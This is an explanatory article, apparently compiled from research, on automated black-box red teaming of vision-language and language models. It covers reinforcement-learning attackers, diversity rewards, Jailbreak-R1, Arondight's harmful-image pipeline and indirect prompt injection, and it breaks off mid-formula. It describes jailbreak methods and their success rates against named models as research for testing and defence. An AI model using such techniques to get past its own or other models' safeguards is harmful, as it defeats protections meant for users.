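# Black-box search for harmful images and prompts that break vision-language models, and the use of reinforcement learning to vary them

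## Vision-language models, black-box access and reinforcement learning

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes images and text as input and answers in text. For example, a user can upload a photo of a broken tap and ask how to fix it. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with violence or fraud, but this training does not always work. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its developers trained it to refuse. Red teaming is testing a system by trying to make it fail, so that its developers can fix the failures.

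A tester can vary both the text and the image given to a VLM, which allows far more combinations than people could try by hand. Researchers have therefore built systems in which one model (the attacker) produces test cases for another (the target). Several of these systems train the attacker with reinforcement learning, scoring each attempt and making the attacker more likely to produce attempts like those that scored well. They can do this without access to the target's internals.

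### How a picture reaches the language model

Most current VLMs follow one template, which *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025) describes as a visual encoder, a connector and a language model. *Vision Inference Former* (2026) gives the template in equations. The image encoder E takes an image I and returns a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), which between them represent the patches of the picture:

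V = E(I) = [v₁, v₂, …, v_N]

The language model cannot use these directly, because it expects vectors of the kind it uses for words. The connector f translates them:

Z_image = f(V)

The user's message becomes a second sequence of vectors, Z_text, with one vector for each token (a word or a piece of a word). The system appends these to the image vectors to form a single sequence, Z = [Z_image, Z_text]. The language model then generates its answer one token at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, given Z and the answer so far.

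Connectors are usually simple. LLaVA, an open VLM used in many safety experiments, has a two-layer network that keeps one vector per image patch, according to *Lost in Embeddings* (2025). Qwen2.5-VL first merges each group of four neighbouring patches, which shortens the sequence passed to the language model. Some other designs feed the visual information into the language model's inner layers instead of placing it at the front. The image encoder also accounts for a fairly small share of the system's parameters, as the survey *Towards Efficient Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out, and the reasoning happens in the language model. Builders often start with an existing language model, as with the Qwen3-based VLM described in *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025), so a VLM's refusal behaviour initially comes from a text model.

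### Refusal training and the second route

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trains its models to refuse. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates examples of good responses to safety-related requests, including refusals. In the second stage, the model writes its own responses, and a grader rewards it for complying or refusing appropriately. Both stages make a refusal the likely continuation of a request that resembles the dangerous ones in training, but neither adds a separate check that every request has to pass.

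This makes refusals sensitive to how a request looks. Yuan and colleagues gave o3, an OpenAI model with refusal training, two differently worded requests for the same technical information about fireworks. It answered one in full and refused the other, which they attribute to training that centres on the apparent intent of the request. Their remedy, which OpenAI built into GPT-5, is to score the response instead. The reward is r = h·s, where h is a helpfulness score and s a safety score, each between 0 and 1. A clearly unsafe answer therefore earns nothing however useful it is, and a safe partial answer can earn more than a bare refusal. They compared two models that differed only in this part of their training. The new method improved safety on dual-use requests (those with both legitimate and harmful uses) and left it about the same on openly malicious ones. The experiment did not compare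 requests made through text with requests made through images, so it doesn't show how much of the gain carries over to images.

A picture can carry part or all of a request. The language model receives image and text as one sequence, and the meaning of a typed question may depend entirely on the image. Text-only safety training covers only the typed part. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and consistently finds that safety training in one modality does not automatically extend to the other. *Text2VLM* (2025) compares harmful prompts from five datasets in a text-only form and in a form that uses an image. The LLaVA and VILA models it tested refused less often when the prompt used an image, especially for medical requests. On the other datasets, they already refused fairly few of the text-only prompts, so the refusal rate could not fall as far.

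Models also make the opposite error and refuse harmless requests. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ContraSafe-VL*, give the example of a model that declines to write an article condemning domestic violence because the attached image is upsetting. In their other example, a request for help planning an event seems innocent, but the attached photograph shows a riot. Making a model more cautious about all images would help it handle the riot request but make it more likely to refuse the article. Wu and colleagues therefore built training data that keeps the text fixed and changes the picture. They used an image-editing model to turn safe pairings of text and image into unsafe ones and unsafe pairings into safe ones, had three other models vote on each label, and kept 10,115 pairs in which the same text is acceptable with one picture and unacceptable with the other. Part of the training also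 keeps the response fixed and teaches the model to prefer it more strongly with the picture it belongs to than with the other picture.

Such training raised Qwen2-VL-7B's average score on eight safety benchmarks, where 100 is the best score, from 71.5 to 96.9. The newer Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 92.0 to 96.4. All three models that Wu and colleagues trained had their lowest final score on JailBreaKV, a benchmark of deliberate jailbreak attempts, where Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 60.0 to 79.6. These benchmarks are fixed test sets, and an attacker who can see the answers and try again is a harder opponent. There is also evidence that pictures weaken refusals beyond what they add to the meaning of a request. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PolyJailbreak*, attribute this to weaker safety constraints on visual input.

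### Two meanings of "harmful image"

The phrase "harmful image" has two meanings in this literature. In tests of VLMs, it usually means a picture that the tester gives the target model as part of the input. Any harm is in the text the model returns, and the picture itself may be violent or innocuous.

In tests of text-to-image models, which generate a picture from a written description, the harmful image is an output the model should have refused to produce. The judge therefore has to assess an image instead of the written answer a VLM would give.

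Toxic replies from a VLM and prohibited images from a text-to-image model are easy to confuse, because a text-to-image model can also serve as the attacker in a VLM test. Wang and Ma (2026) use one this way in *RedDiffuser* and measure the two failures separately. One classifier scores the VLM's reply for toxicity, while two image checkers test whether the picture is sexual, violent or otherwise unsuitable. A picture can pass both checkers and still elicit a toxic reply. Some VLMs can also call an image generator, so a VLM test can itself produce a prohibited image. A success rate for one kind of failure gives no information about the other.

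### Access and the attack loop

Security researchers classify attacks by how much the attacker knows. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. For a neural network, the weights are especially valuable because they let the attacker compute gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel would change the output. This method suits images particularly well because pixel values, unlike words, vary continuously. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can only send inputs and read outputs. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights. NIST describes black-box attacks as the most practical kind because they use the same interfaces as ordinary users.

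Black-box access comes in degrees. Some systems return a confidence score with each answer, and an attacker can use small changes in that score to estimate a gradient. Others return only the final decision. A commercial chatbot is closer to the second case because it returns text. Red teamers get a graded score by passing the text to a judge, which may be a classifier, another language model or a person. They can also develop a test case on a model whose weights they have, then try it on a black-box model. Success on the second model is called transfer, which NIST counts among the black-box methods.

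In each round, the attacker proposes an image and a text, the target answers, the judge scores the answer, and the attacker uses the score to make a better proposal. Only the target is a black box. The researchers own the attacker model, so they can train it by changing its weights.

Systems in this field differ most in the last step. In some, the attacker's weights stay fixed, and it adapts by reading the record of earlier attempts and writing a new one. In others, the attacker is trained on the scores, so what it learns stays in its weights and carries over to new tasks. The first kind is easier to set up, while the second needs many more queries before the training helps. Both are harder tests than a fixed benchmark. NIST notes that the field has a history of publishing weakly tested defences that stronger attacks later break, and it recommends evaluating defences against attackers who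 adapt.

The usual summary of the outcome is the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the judge calls the target's answer harmful. PolyJailbreak defines it for N malicious instructions, where yᵢ is the target's answer to the i-th:

ASR = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[judge(yᵢ) = harmful]

The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If the judge flags 30 answers out of 200, the rate is 15%.

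The success rate depends on how the judge defines success and how many attempts the attacker gets. Wang and colleagues count an answer as harmful if it gives away useful steps or principles, even when it also contains an explicit refusal. A stricter definition would give a lower rate on the same answers. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, use a classifier that outputs a probability of toxicity, and they report the share of toxic responses at a range of thresholds. To see the effect of more attempts, suppose each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success. An attacker with one attempt per instruction then has a success rate of 10%. With ten attempts, if any one success counts, the rate against the same target is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

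### Embeddings and diffusion

A success rate also doesn't show whether an attacker found many different weaknesses or kept finding the same one. To tell these cases apart, researchers measure how similar the test cases are, generally using embeddings. An embedding is a vector that a model assigns to a sentence or picture, so that items with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The vectors inside a VLM, described above, are embeddings of tokens and image patches. To compare test prompts, researchers use a separate model that produces one vector for the whole sentence.

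Cosine similarity measures the angle between two such vectors a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and the denominator divides by their lengths. The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) the numerator is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. For (3, 4) and (−4, 3) it is 0. Two prompts that make the same request in different words should score high, though a count of shared words would call them different. (The formula that Hong and colleagues print squares the two lengths. For embeddings scaled to length one it makes no difference.)

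An attacker that has to produce pictures usually uses a diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion. A diffusion model starts with an image of random noise and removes a little of the noise at a time, based on the current image and the written description, until a clean picture remains after a set number of steps. Different starting noise gives a different picture for the same description. Because each step is partly random, one can treat the process as a series of actions with a single score at the end. Wang and Ma do this to train an image generator by reinforcement learning.

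### Policy, reward and the KL penalty

In reinforcement learning the policy is the model under training, seen as a probability distribution over its outputs. For an attacker that writes prompts, π(x) is the probability that it writes the prompt x. The reward is a number that says how well an output did. Training by policy gradient then repeats one kind of update, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives in this general shape:

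Δθ ∝ A · ∇_θ log π_θ(x)

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters. The first factor, A, measures how good x was, and the second is the direction in which to move the parameters to make x more likely. The update therefore makes x more likely when A is positive and less likely when A is negative. A is usually the advantage, which is the reward minus an estimate of the expected reward, rather than the raw reward. Subtracting this baseline makes the update much less noisy without changing its direction on average.

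The formula suits black-box testing because it only requires differentiating the policy's own probability. In Lambert's derivation, the terms that describe the environment drop out because they do not depend on θ. In red teaming, the environment consists of the target and the judge, so the attacker can learn from a target without access to its weights, provided that each attempt receives a score.

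Hong and colleagues write the standard objective for a red-teaming attacker as follows:

maximise E[ R(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ]

E is an average over the attacker's prompts and the target's answers, both of which involve chance. R(y) is the judge's score for the answer y. The prompt x affects this score only through the answer.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from a reference policy π_ref, normally the model before this training began. It is the average of log(π(x)/π_ref(x)) over prompts x that the policy writes. If the reference model would write a prompt once in a thousand times and the policy now writes it once in ten, that prompt contributes log 100, or about 4.6, each time it appears. The penalty is meant to keep the attacker writing natural language. Without it, the attacker may end up writing gibberish that happens to score well,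 because the judge is an imperfect stand-in for what the researchers care about.

The coefficient β sets the exchange rate between the two terms. Lambert derives the policy that maximises this kind of objective, and it has a simple form:

π*(x) ∝ π_ref(x) · exp(R(x)/β)

where R(x), for an attacker, is the average score of the answers that x draws. Take two prompts that the reference model finds equally likely, one scoring 1 and the other 0. With β = 1 the best policy writes the first about 2.7 times as often as the second. With β = 0.1 it does so about 22,000 times as often. Nothing in the objective rewards the attacker for finding a prompt it has not tried before, and in practice, Hong and colleagues found, training on it tends to settle on a few successful prompts and repeat them.

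### Group Relative Policy Optimization

The advantage requires a baseline, and there are several ways to get one. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), for years the common choice for language models, trains a second network to predict the reward. That network is typically about as large as the policy itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method for teaching a model mathematics, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has since spread well beyond mathematics. GRPO has the policy make several attempts at the same task and compares them with each other. If the attempts score r₁ to r_G, the advantage of attempt i is

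Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

with both statistics taken over the group. Suppose an attacker makes four attempts at one task, and the judge scores them 0, 0, 0.25 and 0.75. The mean is 0.25. The squared deviations from it are 0.0625, 0.0625, 0 and 0.25, which average 0.09375, and the square root of that is 0.306.

| Attempt | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.82 |
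| 2 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.82 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.63 |

The update makes the fourth attempt more likely and the first two less likely. The third drew a partly harmful answer, but its reward only equals the group average, so the update neither encourages nor discourages it. This calculation divides the sum of squares by four, as *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026) does. Software that divides by three gets a standard deviation of 0.354 and somewhat smaller advantages.

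GRPO limits the size of each update in two ways. It uses PPO's clipping rule, under which raising an attempt's probability stops improving the objective once that probability has risen by more than a set proportion since the policy generated the attempt. A matching rule applies when training lowers an attempt's probability. GRPO also keeps the KL penalty but subtracts it from the training objective instead of the reward. DeepSeekMath used 64 attempts per question and a β of 0.04. For a red-teaming attacker, each attempt requires another query to the target and another call to the judge, so a large group is expensive when the target is a commercial model.

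Dividing by the standard deviation can give a small difference in score the same advantage as a much larger one. If three attempts score 0 and the fourth scores 0.25, the fourth gets an advantage of 1.73. If it scores only 0.01, it still gets 1.73, which is more than the advantage of the attempt that scored 0.75 in the table. With a noisy judge, the attacker may be learning from meaningless differences. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that leaves the division out. The two advantages are then 0.19 and 0.0075, which seems more sensible here, though it also shrinks the signal from hard tasks on which only one attempt makes some progress.

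When all the attempts in a group score the same, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from them. *RePO* (2025) notes that this happens when tasks are too easy or too hard, and when the policy's outputs have become too similar. An attacker facing a well-defended target can therefore use a whole group of queries, score zero on every one, and learn nothing about where to search next.

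## Curiosity-driven red teaming: rewarding an attacker for new prompts

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning to train one language model to find another's failures. Their target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. Gopher also served as the attacker and wrote questions that might open a conversation. A smaller classifier judged the replies by estimating the probability r that each was offensive. Both the attacker and the target handled only text, as they did in the work that followed most directly.

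Before any training, Perez and colleagues sampled half a million questions from the attacker, and 3.7% of them drew an offensive reply. They fine-tuned the attacker on these failures and then trained it by reinforcement learning with a reward of −log(1 − r). This reward keeps growing as the classifier becomes more certain that a reply is offensive, from 2.3 at r = 0.9 to 4.6 at r = 0.99. A KL penalty was meant to stop the attacker from collapsing onto one high-scoring question. At the weakest penalty they tried, over 40% of the questions drew an offensive reply, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because the attacker kept producing versions of a question that worked well, about what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. With the strongest penalty, the attacker's questions were about as varied and as effective as those of paid human testers.

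Variety matters because automated testing is meant to find what people miss, and an attacker that keeps repeating one question adds little. Perez and colleagues listed the 100 phrases most strongly associated with offensive replies, and 37 of them never appeared in a dataset produced by human testers.

### Why a successful attacker repeats itself

The repetition follows from the training objective, which rewards the attacker for successful prompts and so makes it write them more often. Another prompt might work equally well, but the attacker gets no reward for it until it happens to write it, and that becomes less likely as probability shifts to prompts that have already succeeded. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026), which proposes a different way of training attackers, describes the end state as an attacker that writes a single high-reward prompt with high probability.

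Newer models and training methods have not removed the problem. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter attacker with GRPO and rewarded only success. Tava also kept training the target, a smaller model, on the attacks that had succeeded against it. To measure variety, Tava had the attacker write eight prompts for each of 26 harmful requests and averaged the cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between the embeddings of prompts for the same request. After 24 updates, the average distance had fallen by 37 to 39% in three separate runs, while the success rate of the first attempt had risen from 4% or less to between 58% and 85%. The prompts had also become longer, and longer prompts tend to have more similar embeddings, but the distance still fell by 28 to 32% when Tava compared prompts of similar length.

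A follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), looked for the cause. In the three earlier runs, successful attacks were more alike than attacks overall at every one of 72 updates, including the first. In new runs, attacks that most resembled an earlier success worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than the rest. Rewarding success therefore pulls the attacker towards a group of attacks that was already less varied than its usual output. Late in one run, more than 80% of the attacks began with the same four words.

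Training the target delayed this narrowing but did not prevent it. After 12 updates, an attacker facing a fixed target had lost half its spread, while one facing a target that kept learning had lost 11%. After 24 updates, the losses were 48% and 45%. Tava had only one run per condition, and early results varied a lot between runs, so the delay is less certain than the eventual narrowing. Black-box testing usually involves a fixed target.

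### An objective with entropy and novelty

Hong and colleagues keep the harm score and the KL penalty from the standard objective and add three terms:

maximise E[ R(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ_E · log π(x) + λ_W · B_W(x) + λ_M · B_M(x) ]

The third term, the entropy bonus, is based on −log π(x), which is large when the policy was unlikely to write the prompt x. A prompt the policy writes half the time gets 0.7, and one it writes once in a hundred times gets 4.6. The average of this value over the policy's prompts is the policy's entropy, which is highest when the policy spreads its probability evenly.

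B_W rewards new wording. It is the negative of SelfBLEU, a score for how many short word sequences a prompt shares with those the attacker has already written during training. B_M rewards new meaning, and is the negative of the cosine similarity between the prompt's embedding and those of the same earlier prompts. The printed formula for B_M adds up the similarities, which would soon outweigh the harm score. Since Hong and colleagues describe the term as bounded between 0 and 1, their software presumably averages the similarities instead. Arondight, a later system for testing VLMs, applies a version of this objective to pairs of image and text.

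It may seem odd to include both a KL penalty and an entropy bonus. *PISmith* (2026), which trains attackers against AI agents, explains the relation by splitting the penalty in two:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = −H(π) + H(π, π_ref)

H(π) is the policy's entropy, so reducing the KL divergence encourages variety. But the second term, the cross-entropy, grows when the policy writes prompts to which the reference model assigns low probability. The reference is an ordinary language model that isn't especially good at finding failures, so staying close to it limits the attacker. *PISmith* drops the KL penalty and keeps only the entropy bonus.

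Hong and colleagues keep both but set β to 0.001 and λ_E to 0.01, so the pull towards the reference is weak. Leaving novelty aside, the best policy under their objective is

π*(x) ∝ π_ref(x)^(β/(β+λ_E)) · exp( R(x)/(β+λ_E) )

The exponent on π_ref is 1/11. If one prompt is a thousand times less likely than another under the reference model, and both score the same, the attacker still writes the less likely one about half as often as the other. This is only a weak constraint toward natural language, so it makes sense that Hong and colleagues added a separate penalty for gibberish in some experiments.

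### What the entropy bonus costs

A small example shows the effect of an entropy bonus alone. Suppose an attacker can ask three types of harmless question, about travel, cooking and sport, which earn rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. An attacker that only maximises reward always asks about travel. With an entropy bonus of weight λ, the best policy chooses each type with probability proportional to exp(R/λ), where R is its reward. The best policy under a KL penalty has the same form when the reference model assigns every type equal probability.

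| Policy | Travel | Cooking | Sport | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure maximisation | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.900 |
| Entropy bonus, λ = 0.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 0.858 |
| Entropy bonus, λ = 0.5 | 40% | 33% | 27% | 0.813 |

At λ = 0.1, the attacker's average reward is 0.042 below the maximum. The entropy of this policy is 0.83, so the bonus is 0.083, about twice the shortfall. At λ = 0.5, the attacker writes the three prompts nearly equally often, and the shortfall is 0.087. *Stable-GFlowNet* trains the attacker to write each prompt with probability proportional to its reward. In this example, the probabilities would be 38, 33 and 29%, and the average reward would be 0.808.

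The three types earn similar rewards, so varying among them lowers the average reward only slightly. If sport earned only 0.1, asking about it 27% of the time would be a poor use of queries, but an entropy bonus with λ = 0.5 would cut its share to about 10%.

A more serious limitation is that an entropy bonus rewards variety among prompts even when they all ask the same type of question. Suppose there are ten ways to word the travel question, each with a reward of 0.9, and only one way to word each of the other two questions. At λ = 0.1, travel prompts now make up 95% of the best policy's output. The policy has more entropy than before but covers the three types less evenly.

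The bonus also depends only on the policy's current probabilities, not on what the attacker has already asked. A question asked ten thousand times therefore counts the same as one never asked, if both are equally likely now. An attacker could ask the same three types of question in the same proportions indefinitely and receive the same bonus each time.

Rewarding the attacker for questions unlike its past ones changes this. Suppose the attacker has asked many travel questions, so a new one has an average similarity of 0.6 to its past questions, while a sport question has a similarity of 0.2. With a novelty weight of 1, the travel question now earns 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and the sport question earns 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. The attacker moves to sport until repetition lowers that reward too. A new type of question that earned only 0.5 for harm would also beat travel if its similarity to past questions were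 below 0.2.

### Testing the curiosity-driven attacker

The attacker in all of Hong and colleagues' experiments was a 137-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which was small even for 2024. They compared their method with the plain reinforcement-learning method of Perez and colleagues and with a variant that rewards varied replies from the target. Two other baselines prompted the attacker without training it, one of them with examples of earlier successes.

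In the first experiment, the attacker received the first four words of a film review and added a few more. The target, another small GPT-2 model, then continued the text. Each method produced 100,000 test cases. Across the range of toxicity thresholds, the curiosity-driven attacker drew toxic continuations about as often as the other trained attackers, and its prompts were clearly more varied in wording and meaning.

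The second experiment used two targets that follow instructions, GPT2-alpaca and Dolly-v2-7B, with 40,000 test cases per method. Here the curiosity-driven attacker did better on both harm and variety. Hong and colleagues suggest that effective prompts are harder to find in this setting, so wider exploration helps. The attacker rewarded for varied replies often kept sending similar prompts, because one prompt can produce many different answers.

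Simpler ways to get variety worked less well than the full method. A heavier KL penalty made the prompts more varied but less effective, and no setting matched the full method on both. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the attacker's word choice more random, helped but fell well short. The entropy bonus alone made the prompts slightly more varied in meaning but not in wording. The novelty rewards accounted for most of the gain, and all three additions together gave the most variety. The weights still needed tuning, since raising the entropy weight from 0.01 to 1 made the prompts much less effective.

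The results on variety are somewhat circular. Hong and colleagues measure variety with SelfBLEU and embedding similarity, which their novelty rewards are also based on, so we should expect an attacker trained on these measures to beat attackers that were not. The results on harm are better evidence, because every trained attacker was optimising the harm score.

The paper's most cited result concerns LLaMA2-7b-chat, which Meta had trained with human feedback to avoid toxic output. An earlier test with a fixed set of prompts had found no toxic replies. The curiosity-driven attacker found 196 prompts that drew replies the classifier labeled toxic. If this run also produced 40,000 test cases, about one in 200 succeeded. In a pilot study, 16 people each had five minutes to find such prompts, and none of their 100 attempts drew a reply with a toxicity probability above 0.5.

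But the replies that Hong and colleagues print are mostly strange rather than toxic. One says that college football is not a real activity, and another says that a child cannot do anything for a parent. The classifier gave them toxicity probabilities of 51% and 85%, respectively. The target's instructions were to explain when a question made no sense, and it seems to have done so with sensible questions. This is a fault in the target, but the test was meant to find toxic replies. An attacker rewarded for novelty will find unusual errors in the classifier as readily as it finds unusual weaknesses in the target.

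### Separating the goals from the attacks

In a different approach, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) free the attacker from having to choose what to attack. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* first uses a language model to produce a long and varied list of goals, either by inventing them or by extracting them from an existing dataset of harmful requests. Each goal comes with a criterion, which becomes a yes-or-no question for a judge model. The reward is the judge's probability of "yes", so the method can use thousands of goals without a separate classifier for each.

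They then train an attacker to pursue these goals over several steps. The attacker makes five attempts at each goal during training. After each attempt, it learns whether it succeeded, and from the second attempt on it earns more for an attack unlike its earlier ones. The total reward is a product:

R = R_success × R_example × R_diversity × R_length

R_example applies only to the first attempt and keeps it close to a sample attack for that goal. Since the samples differ from goal to goal, this stops the attacker from using the same text for every goal. R_diversity applies to the later attempts. R_length penalises long attacks, because the attacker could otherwise make its attacks look more varied by adding irrelevant text. Multiplying the terms makes it hard to score well while doing badly on any of them. An attack with a success score of 0.9 and a diversity score of 0.1 gets 0.09 when the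 scores are multiplied, but would get 0.5 if they were averaged.

Beutel and colleagues also changed how they measure similarity. Two attacks can use the same trick for different goals, and their embeddings will differ because of the goals. The researchers therefore find the directions in embedding space that represent the goals and remove them before comparing attacks. For example, suppose an embedding has three entries, where the first two encode the goal and the third encodes the style. The attacks (0.8, 0, 0.6) and (0, 0.8, 0.6) have a cosine similarity of 0.36. Setting the first two entries to zero turns both into (0, 0, 0.6), which raises the similarity to 1.

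The method was tested on GPT-4 Turbo, using attackers about the size of GPT-3.5 and 654 goals held back from training. Attacks were scored as successes or failures with OpenAI's moderation classifier. Diversity is the average cosine distance between attacks, and style diversity is the same measure with the goal directions removed.

| Method | Success rate | Diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
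| Prompting with one example | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Curiosity-driven method | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Generated goals, single step | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Multi-step | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Multi-step, rewarded for style | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The multi-step attackers succeed somewhat less often than plain reinforcement learning, but their attacks are far more varied. The comparison with the curiosity-driven method is less reliable, partly because that method's success rate varied widely over three training runs, averaging 0.69 with a reported spread of 0.42. Beutel and colleagues also compared the method's prompts only with those from the last ten batches, whereas Hong and colleagues used the whole training history.

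The multi-step attackers also mostly failed at their assigned goals, with a success rate of 3% by the goal-specific criterion, compared with 15% for the single-step version. The success score averaged the moderation score and the goal-specific score, and the attackers learned to raise the first and largely ignore the second. They did much better in a separate test with only a goal-specific reward. That test involved indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or other outside text that the target reads. Multi-step training raised the success rate from 2% to 42%, or to 35% with the reward for style.

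Results also varied considerably between runs and were sensitive to the reward design. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) similarly reports that adding a diversity reward sometimes produced a more effective and more varied attacker, but it made training less stable, and some runs collapsed.

### Staged rewards in Jailbreak-R1

A novelty reward can't help much if the attacker rarely succeeds. *Jailbreak-R1* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by changing the reward during training. The attacker, which starts as the open language model Qwen2.5-7B, is trained in three stages.

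In the first stage, the model learns from about 2,000 example attacks, each with a written plan, without reinforcement learning. In the second stage, it trains with GRPO in groups of six attempts, without involving the target. An attempt scores 0 unless it keeps the intent of the assigned request, in which case it scores 1, plus up to 1 more depending on how it ranks for variety within its group.

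The third stage adds the target model. A successful attack receives a reward of 1 plus the variety bonus, and a failed one receives 0. Since most attacks on a well-defended model would fail, Guo and colleagues first weaken the target by fine-tuning it on harmful answers. They make three versions and train the attacker against the weakest first and the strongest last. When they trained against the original target instead, successes were rare and the reward did not rise steadily.

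This design gives the novelty bonus only to successful attacks, whereas under Hong and colleagues' sum, a prompt that fails completely can still earn a reward for being new. The bonus also lets GRPO keep learning when all six attempts succeed. Their rewards then range from 1 to 2 instead of being equal, so the attacker learns to favour the more unusual ones.

On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, Jailbreak-R1 had an average success rate of 65% against eight models, while the next best method averaged 52%. Its rate ranged from 36% on Claude 3.5 to 89.5% on Vicuna-7B, and its diversity score was between 0.96 and 0.99 on every model. A version without the first stage averaged 56%, with diversity scores of 0.84 to 0.88, so the examples imitated in that stage accounted for much of the variety. Guo and colleagues found that later training generally raised success and reduced variety,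 even with the bonus.

The bonus compares an attempt only with others in the same group, so an attacker could write the same six varied prompts every time it met a request and keep earning the bonus. Beutel and colleagues' reward compares an attempt with earlier ones, but only within a series of successive attempts at one goal.

### Whether new wording means a new weakness

These measures all compare prompts, while a developer wants to know how many separate faults the target has. A change of wording can matter, since o3 answered one version of the fireworks request and refused another. But many different prompts can also exploit the same fault. Hong and colleagues noticed that their attacker sometimes sent Dolly incomplete sentences, which the model tended to continue instead of treating them as instructions. Those prompts could have no words in common and still expose only that one fault.

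Automatic diversity measures often miss how similar the attacks are. Beutel and colleagues read the attacks from the curiosity-driven method and found them fairly uniform, despite seemingly high diversity scores. In Tava's follow-up, the average distance between embeddings of attacks on the same request fell by about half in two of the three runs. A measure based on shared three-word sequences stayed within 4% of its starting value throughout. It started close to its maximum, so it could not show much change in either direction.

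Embeddings can be more sensitive to what an attack prompt requests than to its strategy, meaning its method of persuasion, such as presenting the request as fiction. In *CoFiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of attack prompts that shared a harmful request, a strategy or both. Across two embedding models and two lists of strategies, changing only the strategy lowered the similarity by 0.07 to 0.13, while changing only the request lowered it by 0.28 to 0.37. An attacker rewarded for distance in embedding space can therefore gain much more reward by changing the request than by finding a new strategy.

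A more practical test is to train the target on the attacks and see whether it resists new ones. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for indirect prompt injection in *PIPETTE*, using two existing attackers, *PISmith* and RL-Hammer. Against the model Qwen3-4B, *PISmith* succeeded in 68.75% of cases during training and RL-Hammer in 33.39%. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each attacker's successful attacks and tested both copies with three new kinds of attack. *PISmith*'s attacks were less useful as training data, even though *PISmith* had succeeded more often. Under the strongest new attack, the copy trained on *PISmith*'s attacks failed 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

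He and colleagues attribute this partly to repeated strategies. Both methods encourage variety, through entropy or differences between texts, but an attacker can meet these criteria by rephrasing one strategy or adding unrelated text. The two attackers also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that repetition caused the gap. It does show that neither a high success rate nor an entropy bonus guarantees attacks that are useful for training.

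He and colleagues trained an attacker that earns extra reward when a successful attack contains components that earlier successes did not. After three models were trained on its attacks, adaptive attacks on AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents, succeeded against them between 0 and 10% of the time. They also used a new training method for the defending model, so the reward for new strategies accounts for only part of this result. TreeTeaming, a system for testing VLMs, also searches for new strategies rather than new wording.

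## Arondight: harmful images paired with varied prompts

The attackers described so far write only text. *Arondight* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2024) applied the curiosity-driven objective to VLMs by pairing each prompt with a picture and rewarding the attacker for prompts that match it. In its tests, 84.5% of attacks on GPT-4 produced a harmful answer, compared with 33.5% for text-only jailbreaks from earlier papers. Most of that gap seems to come from the pictures. Reinforcement learning's contribution is much less clear, because *Arondight* did not test the same pictures with prompts from an untrained model.

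### The five steps

Arondight works in five steps. The first prepares instructions for an image generator, and the second produces the pictures and prompts. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4's image function to draw scenes from 14 scenarios that OpenAI's rules prohibit, and they trained a language model with reinforcement learning to write the prompts. The third step combines pictures and prompts at random into test cases. The fourth sets the length of the attack, either a single message or a series of three questions on the same subject. In the fifth, a judge scores the target's answers, and the attacker receives the scores as its reward.

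Through these scores, the target's answers affect the prompts but never the images, so Arondight searches for prompts to go with a fixed stock of images. Chen, Li and colleagues, whose own system appeared a year later, criticise Arondight for lacking effective feedback from the target's answers. This criticism is fair for the images but too strong for the prompts. The attacker does learn from a score when it writes prompts, although the score doesn't show why an attempt failed.

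GPT-4 both generates the images and is one of the targets, although Liu and colleagues describe the image-generating model as separate from the target. A model might respond more readily to images that its own image function did not refuse to generate. Liu and colleagues could have tested this with images from a second source.

### A reward for matching the picture

In the notation used above, the attacker's objective is

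maximise E[ R(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ_E · log π(x) + λ₁ · S₁(x) + λ₂ · S₂(x) + λ_S · cos(E_I(I), E_T(x)) ]

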